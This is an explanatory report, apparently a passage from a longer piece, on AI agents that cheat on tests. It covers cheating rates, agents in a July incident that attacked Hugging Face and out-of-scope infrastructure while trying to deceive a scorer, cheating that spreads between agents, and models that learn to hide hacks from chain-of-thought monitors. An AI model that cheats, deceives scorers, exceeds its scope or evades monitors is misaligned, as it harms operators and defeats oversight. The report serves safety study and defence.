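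The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent. In its own cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. Operators therefore cannot predict how often a model will cheat just from who made it or how capable it is. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

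A low average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario. The published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model would score 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. An operator whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also makes it harder for operators to check whether their work resembles one of the scenarios.

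Cheating that is rare on any one task can also become likely over many tasks. If an agent has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

Conditions in use may also differ from those in the test. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had impossible tasks, large budgets and a way to exchange messages. Contact with other agents makes a particularly large difference. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, which a test of single agents would have missed. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too.

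The rate of cheating in tests does not measure how much harm the cheating will do. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about large ones. Anthropic's study gives this view some support, so a high rate is a good reason to delay a release. A low rate is weaker evidence of safety, because the most damaging subgoals may depend on circumstances that no test has reproduced.

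### Instructions and permissions

The July agents worked without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers, because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do. Afterwards, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. The instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, this setup could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the baseline.

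That figure is relative to the earlier rate, which OpenAI does not give. If agents had previously attacked such infrastructure in 30 percent of runs, they would now do so in fewer than 0.3 percent. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The size of the effect is still surprising, because the July agents already had an instruction to use only the intended flaw, and many knowingly broke it. As in the shutdown experiments, the exact wording seems to matter. Anthropic found that strict prohibitions backfired, but in that study the model was still being trained, and breaking the rule earned it a reward. Operators should not assume that an instruction that works after training will be harmless during it.

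Codex also has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent can carry it out. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI tested the reviewer on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The reviewer can also interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI does not report how often such false alarms occur.

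Operators who need to test a model without these safeguards have to rely on containment instead. OpenAI is placing risky tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a fault in one layer does not let the model out.

### Reading the chain of thought

A language model often writes down a subgoal before acting on it. OpenAI's agents reasoned very openly about trying to deceive the scorer. Anyone can read a chain of thought, and a second model can read thousands of them. Reading a plan from a network's internal activity, as researchers did in Sokoban, is harder because it requires a good guess about which concepts to look for.

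After the attack, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most capable models. The monitors look at the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it reached this conclusion in hindsight. In June, on-call staff had received an alert and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter as much as the monitor.

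METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring system that OpenAI was using on 21 July and found several gaps. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October 2026, OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

If operators penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it, as research at OpenAI showed in 2025. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately produced such a model by training a small Qwen model on programming tasks under pressure from a monitor. After training, the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of the model's hacks, so an operator who looked only at the number of alarms would have thought the training had worked.

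Anwar and colleagues then tried to undo the damage without using a monitor in training. They had the model produce several chains of thought z₁ to zₙ for the same task x, each followed by an output o. They rewarded each chain of thought according to how much more likely it made its own output than the others did:

log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [(1/n) Σ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

(They also divide this by the length of the output.) Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after the only other one. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. If the output is equally likely after both, the reasoning carries no information about it and the reward is 0.

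With a limit on how far the model could change what it did after a given chain of thought, this training raised the share of hacks that the monitor caught to 37.4 percent, with false alarms on 3.9 percent of honest runs. Without the limit, the monitor caught 54.5 percent but raised false alarms on 20.1 percent of honest runs. In 1,000 runs with 100 hacks, the monitor would miss 17 more hacks with the limit but raise about 146 fewer false alarms. Even without the limit, it missed almost half of the hacks, so it is much safer not to train against the monitor at all.

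Reasoning can also become less informative when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. Several leading models scored well. Anwar and colleagues used similar scores, from 0 to 4, to measure the effect of training a model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Anwar and colleagues' method recovered 56 percent of this loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. An operator could track such a score throughout training, but as Emmons and colleagues point out, it does not test whether a model can deliberately evade a monitor.

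Even a readable chain of thought may leave out what matters. AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating, and in other cases considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Asking them afterwards was also unreliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Monitors therefore need to look at actions as well as words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that some newer designs reason in numbers instead of text, which would leave much less to read. Training a model to choose among internal codes, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggest, could have the same drawback.

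### Checking stored tools before reuse

Operators need to do more than watch an agent work if it can use tools from earlier runs. Lin and colleagues point out that tools written by agents come with no outside record of how they were made or checked. They tested a framework whose agents store their own tools and found that its security scanner blocked only 1 of 40 attacks. Operators should find out what a scanner catches before relying on it.

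Most of the tools in EvolveTool-Bench failed on new inputs, even though agents had completed tasks with them. A reviewer should therefore run each tool on inputs the agent has not seen, and check which files and networks the tool can reach. The reviewer should repeat this before an agent uses the tool for a different purpose or combines it with another. These reviews take time, and somebody has to supply the right answers for the new inputs.

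What happens to work that fails the review also matters. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat from the shared record even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. These experiments concern submitted solutions, but the same could easily happen with stored tools. It would be safer to review each contribution before other agents can see it, and to keep rejected ones where only people can read them. Agents would then wait longer for useful tools, and some might repeat mistakes they could have read about.

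### Finding the cause after an incident

When these measures fail, operators can try to find out which rewards produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

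METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators would also remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour still develops. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation also requires access to the model, but neither inquiry into the July attack could query the main model involved. A company that shuts down a dangerous model should therefore keep a secure copy for investigators.
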